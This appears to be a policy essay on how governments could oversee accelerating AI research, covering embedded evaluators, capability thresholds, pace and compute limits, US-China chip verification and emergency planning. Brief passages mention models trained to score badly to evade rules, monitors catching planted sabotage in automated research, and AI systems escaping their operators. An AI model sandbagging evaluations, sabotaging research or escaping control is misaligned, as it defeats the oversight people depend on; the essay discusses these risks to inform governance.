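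Someone has to check these reports. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that self-reporting can't replace outside oversight. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest placing auditors inside some companies, much as regulators place inspectors in the largest banks.

METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration was an early trial of such access. ETV Bharat quotes Sam McCandlish of Anthropic as saying the assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators the company promised in September. Those evaluators began work in October on different terms, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

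| | Acceleration assessment | Embedded team |
|---|---|---|
| METR staff | Equivalent of two and a half full-time | Six |
| Access | Selected internal data and about fifteen interviews | Office space, company laptops and most of the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use |
| What Anthropic may remove from publications | Any non-public information | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture |
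| What METR may say about removals | That they happened, and whether its findings depended on them | What kind of material Anthropic removed, and whether METR thinks the removal was justified |

As written, the new terms are much better. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also describes information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. METR relied heavily on such information for its conclusions about acceleration, so it is unclear how much more of that evidence it could publish under the new terms.

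Evaluators may also be too few to find the important problems. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and that six researchers could spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. They could still find a good deal if they chose what to inspect and gave no warning, but he is right that a larger team would find more.

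Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill can also lose their access. A bill by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have the government assign the testers. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Government testing needs funding, however. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) puts the budget of the US government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year. The Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion a year overseeing drugs.

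### Rules agreed in advance

Legislators could save time by deciding now what should happen if AI later reaches a certain level. 80,000 Hours wants people to draft laws before the next serious AI incident, because the legislators who get involved afterwards will know less about the subject and the public may simply want to punish AI companies.

Senator Mark Kelly's plan would give expert agencies six months to sort AI's dangers into levels and set safeguards for each one. The dangers range from hacking and mass-casualty weapons to systems that escape human control. The levels would resemble the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Kornbluh adds that a law should include default rules that take effect if an agency misses its deadline, as Congress has done for hazardous waste.

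Suppose a rule limited automated research based on how fast a developer's models improve. It would apply when the points gained on a fixed index by the developer's best model, released or not, over the past year were at least twice the developer's yearly gain before October 2025. The developer would then have 14 days to stop adding computing power to automated research. It could add more once its monitors had caught 95% of the sabotage that outside testers planted in its research systems.

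Anthropic uses a doubling of the pace as its own threshold, and its recent figures show how such a rule could fail. Whether the rule takes effect depends on which part of METR's estimate counts:

| The rule takes effect when | Anthropic's figure | Does it take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| The lower end of the interval reaches 2 | 1.5 | No |
| The central estimate reaches 2 | 1.9 | No |
| The upper end of the interval reaches 2 | 2.8 | Yes |

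A company that can choose the number can determine the result. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public report in August put its speed-up below two, although METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, read the later assessment as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

Using the upper end of the interval gives companies a reason to measure precisely, since better data would narrow it. Using the upper end also causes more false alarms, so a sensible law might require extra testing when the upper end reaches two and restrict research only when the central estimate does.

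The rule could also react too late. If the pace suddenly tripled, a 12-month average would take six months to reach double the old pace. By then the developer would have made 18 months of progress at the old pace. A three-month average would reach double in six weeks, but it might depend on only one or two models. Tests that have become too easy could delay the response further. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic became less confident in its August estimate partly because its most concrete tests had begun to become too easy.

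Companies could evade the rule by hiding their best model or training it to score badly. Embedded evaluators and legal protection for whistleblowers would make this harder. No threshold can prevent all evasion, but deceiving its own staff and six outside evaluators would be riskier for a company than just writing a favourable report.

### Limits on the pace itself

Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting how much AI abilities can rise in a given period. Suppose a developer's best model could gain at most 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly the recent pace of the best models. A developer that trained a model ten points above its last one would have to wait eight months before using it, even in its own research. Automating its research would then not speed up progress, at least in the abilities the index measures.

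A developer knows a model's test score only after training it, and by then someone could steal the model. Computing power is easier to limit because a developer has to plan it in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run.

Such a limit doesn't stop progress, because algorithms keep improving. Each tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to Epoch's index, so if efficiency keeps tripling every year, the best score would rise by about seven points a year. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, as they do in small training runs, the score would rise by two or three points a year. But if automated research made them ten times more efficient every year, it would rise by about 15 points a year, as fast as it does now. The proposed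 agreement therefore restricts dangerous research as well as training. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban recursive self-improvement, but AI already writes most of the code at some companies, so a ban would have to specify how much help from AI it allows.

Data centres are another place to apply limits. Chan and colleagues want governments, AI companies and data-centre operators to agree on emergency procedures, including ways to pause particular automated research without shutting down everything else. They also suggest running some tests and research systems on networks with no outside connection. Isolating these systems wouldn't slow progress much, but it would make it harder for AI agents to attack other companies.

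A government could abuse these powers. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let it slow down every company except a favourite. The export controls of June 2026, which singled out Anthropic, show that the concern is realistic. Public criteria based on what a model can do would leave less room for favouritism. Kornbluh also wants citizens and state attorneys general to be able to sue companies that break the rules, so a president couldn't protect a friendly company just by telling an agency to ignore its violations.

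The industry could instead regulate itself under supervision. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a body like FINRA, the organisation that oversees US stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces federal law and a government agency approves its work. Without such supervision, an AI version could be even more prone to favouritism, because the largest companies might write rules that suit them.

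Limits on AI chips also raise fears of mass surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that an H100, an advanced Nvidia AI chip, costs about $40,000, so rules for such chips need not cover phones or laptops. This answers the worry about people's own computers, but governments could still misuse their power over the data centres everyone relies on.

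### "Plan A" and international verification

A country that slows down alone may lose its lead. *AI 2040: Plan A* therefore proposes a deal for the United States and China to slow down together. The AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, published the scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In the scenario in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), two countries declare their AI chips and let each other check how they use them, but each regulates its own companies. The scheme would track 98.5% of chips at audited sites. AI advances quickly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, when models reach the level of human geniuses, both countries pause to do safety research. They then put millions of these systems to work.

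If the deal between the United States and China collapses, neither side should be able to keep the computing power it added while the deal was in force. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country could control a switch that disables the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build its centres in Mongolia and China could build its in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without starting a world war. Either arrangement would reduce what a country could gain by joining the deal, expanding its computing power and then breaking its promise.

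Some of what Plan A requires already exists:

| Part of the plan | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding new AI chips | Feasible in principle, since one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones; older and smuggled chips are harder to find |
| Declaring data centres | Feasible now, because nearly all AI computing takes place in large facilities |
| Checking what the chips do without revealing trade secrets | Prototypes |
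| Switches that a rival can trust | Need further development |
| A US-Chinese agreement on limits | Does not exist |

Inspectors could use recomputation to check what chips do. A device on the data centre's network records fingerprints of the data going in and out. Inspectors later choose some of the work at random and repeat it on hardware they trust. If the results differ from the record, the operator may have run something it didn't declare. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, so inspectors have to distinguish normal variation from cheating.

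Inspectors can check a small sample and still catch most large violations. If 1% of the work in the record is undeclared and each check reliably detects it, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one case (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The number of checks needed is nearly the same for a data centre of any size. But inspectors can't use this method to find chips they don't know about.

The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot of this system with Nvidia chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such methods and publishes both its failures and its successes. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends more test sites, prizes for inventors and one fully verifiable data centre.

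Plan A assumes that the verification technology needs one or two years of development, which could be too slow if AI research becomes fully automated in 2027. The technology looks affordable. The initial equipment would cost several billion dollars, and verification would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion centre.

#### Hidden chips

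Even a small hidden share of chips could be dangerous. If the scheme tracks 98.5% of all chips and the two countries split those equally, each has about 33 times as many declared chips as a secret project that obtained all the rest. At the recent rate of progress, effective compute grows 33-fold in about 16 months, so a secret project with equally good algorithms would be about 16 months behind a country advancing at full speed, but it could catch up if that country stopped for two years.

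Plan A argues that a secret project couldn't keep up with the declared ones. This is more plausible while the declared projects keep advancing, as they do for much of the 2030s in the plan. During a long halt, both sides would need to be able to find a secret project early and restart their own projects quickly.

#### Why rivals might refuse

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that countries may all fear uncontrolled AI and yet have no reason to accept this bargain. He notes that the plan's individual authors give it only a 3% to 15% chance of happening. They also estimate a 48% chance that such a deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were the same every year, the deal would have about an 88% chance of lasting two years, the longest extra time Amodei has asked for. So a short agreement would be worth trying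 even if one lasting until 2040 is unrealistic.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan lets governments see who is using computing power but doesn't say how they would decide what to allow. Thresholds agreed in advance could partly fill this gap, because the two countries would know what evidence would justify a pause or a restart.

The political obstacles are greater. Kornbluh reports that Trump, speaking in China, said the United States opposes "anything to control" AI. A reader commenting on the plan's announcement asked why a government that feared superintelligence would leave it to private companies instead of taking them over.

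The Institute for Progress suggests tightening controls on chips and chip-making equipment to extend the US lead and gain time. This could work without China's consent, but it might convince China that a later offer to slow down was another attempt to hold it back. 80,000 Hours thinks stronger controls would improve the US negotiating position. That seems plausible if the United States offers to relax them in exchange for verified limits, but much less plausible if it intends to keep its lead whatever China does.

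#### Delayed benefits

Slowing AI would postpone cures and other benefits. Plan A argues that even its slower course would bring enormous growth. According to a footnote that a reader quotes, the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s in the plan's economic model, or around 70% a year. Few people would call that stagnation, but the projection is too speculative to justify the plan.

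Chan and colleagues suggest directing AI towards useful work while AI progress is restricted. For example, governments could give computing power to teams working on neglected diseases or promise to buy successful treatments. This would deliver some benefits sooner, though not the ones that require more capable AI.

### Using the time before abilities spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that controlling the leading developers becomes less effective as more people can build similar systems. It divides defences into those that prevent a harmful use, limit the damage as it happens or repair it afterwards. For instance, if criminals clone people's voices to request bank transfers, a bank can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, delay unusual payments and compensate the victims.

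Helen Toner (2025) calls the time between an AI ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She would use this time to strengthen defences rather than try to stop the spread permanently, which she thinks would need increasingly intrusive controls because the same ability keeps getting cheaper. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

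Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models lag by four months, so the delay is short. If a company gave hospitals and power companies a new model two months before its general release, they would have about six months to find and fix flaws in their software before an open model could find the same flaws.

That calculation assumes open-model developers don't catch up during the two months of restricted access. They might discover the same methods independently or steal the model. Copying would be harder before release, because developers often copy a model by collecting its answers. Kornbluh reports that Chinese companies have used tens of thousands of fake accounts to do this.

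Adaptation may also be too slow. Four months is enough to fix many software flaws but far too short to build a vaccine factory. If all AI progress became ten times faster and open models kept up proportionally, the four-month buffer would shrink to 12 days. It is therefore better to prepare defences, such as broadly useful medical countermeasures, against many possible threats than to wait to see which one arrives.

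### Faster government

Chan and colleagues also want governments to use AI in their own work. If research, consultation and drafting take up half of a three-year lawmaking process, and AI makes that half ten times faster, the whole process would take just under 20 months. AI abilities that double every four months would grow about 31-fold in that time, compared with 512-fold over three years. AI can't vote or settle a political dispute, so legislators still have to make time for those steps.

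Officials can also prepare emergency plans and practise them in war games. A plan for an AI system that has escaped its operators could list who is authorised to disconnect a data centre and how to reach them at night. Having those details ready would save hours that drafting tools could not.

A government that runs on AI needs fewer people to carry out its orders, so this proposal could make abuse of power easier. Chan and colleagues suggest publishing the instructions that official AI systems follow and requiring the systems to obey the law. They would also give citizens and civil society groups access to AI that can detect and challenge unlawful uses. These safeguards might work if courts and legislators enforce them, but a leader who ignores the courts could probably ignore the safeguards too.

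### Measures for different speeds

The table shows which measures would help in each kind of takeoff, assuming that governments start work before it begins.

| Measure | Slow (decades) | Moderate (months to years) | Abrupt (days or weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and embedded evaluators | Help governments write better laws | Warn of an acceleration | Help only if evaluators see data almost immediately |
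| Advance thresholds | Governments can revise bad ones | Save months or years of debate | Help only if the response is automatic |
| Limits on pace | May cost more than they gain | Could provide time for safety work | Must already be in force |
| Verification between countries | Can develop gradually | Has to be nearly ready when the takeoff begins | Must already be working |
| General defences and emergency plans | Useful | Useful | Useful, but new defences come too late |
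| AI in government | Useful | Useful | Too slow for most decisions |

Better reporting, research on verification, emergency plans and general defences are worth having however fast AI advances. They are fairly cheap, and most would also help against threats unrelated to a takeoff. Limits on pace are a harder choice because they could delay benefits for little reason if change turns out to be slow. Governments can develop the means to limit the pace now and decide later whether to use them, as long as they agree beforehand on what evidence would justify doing so.
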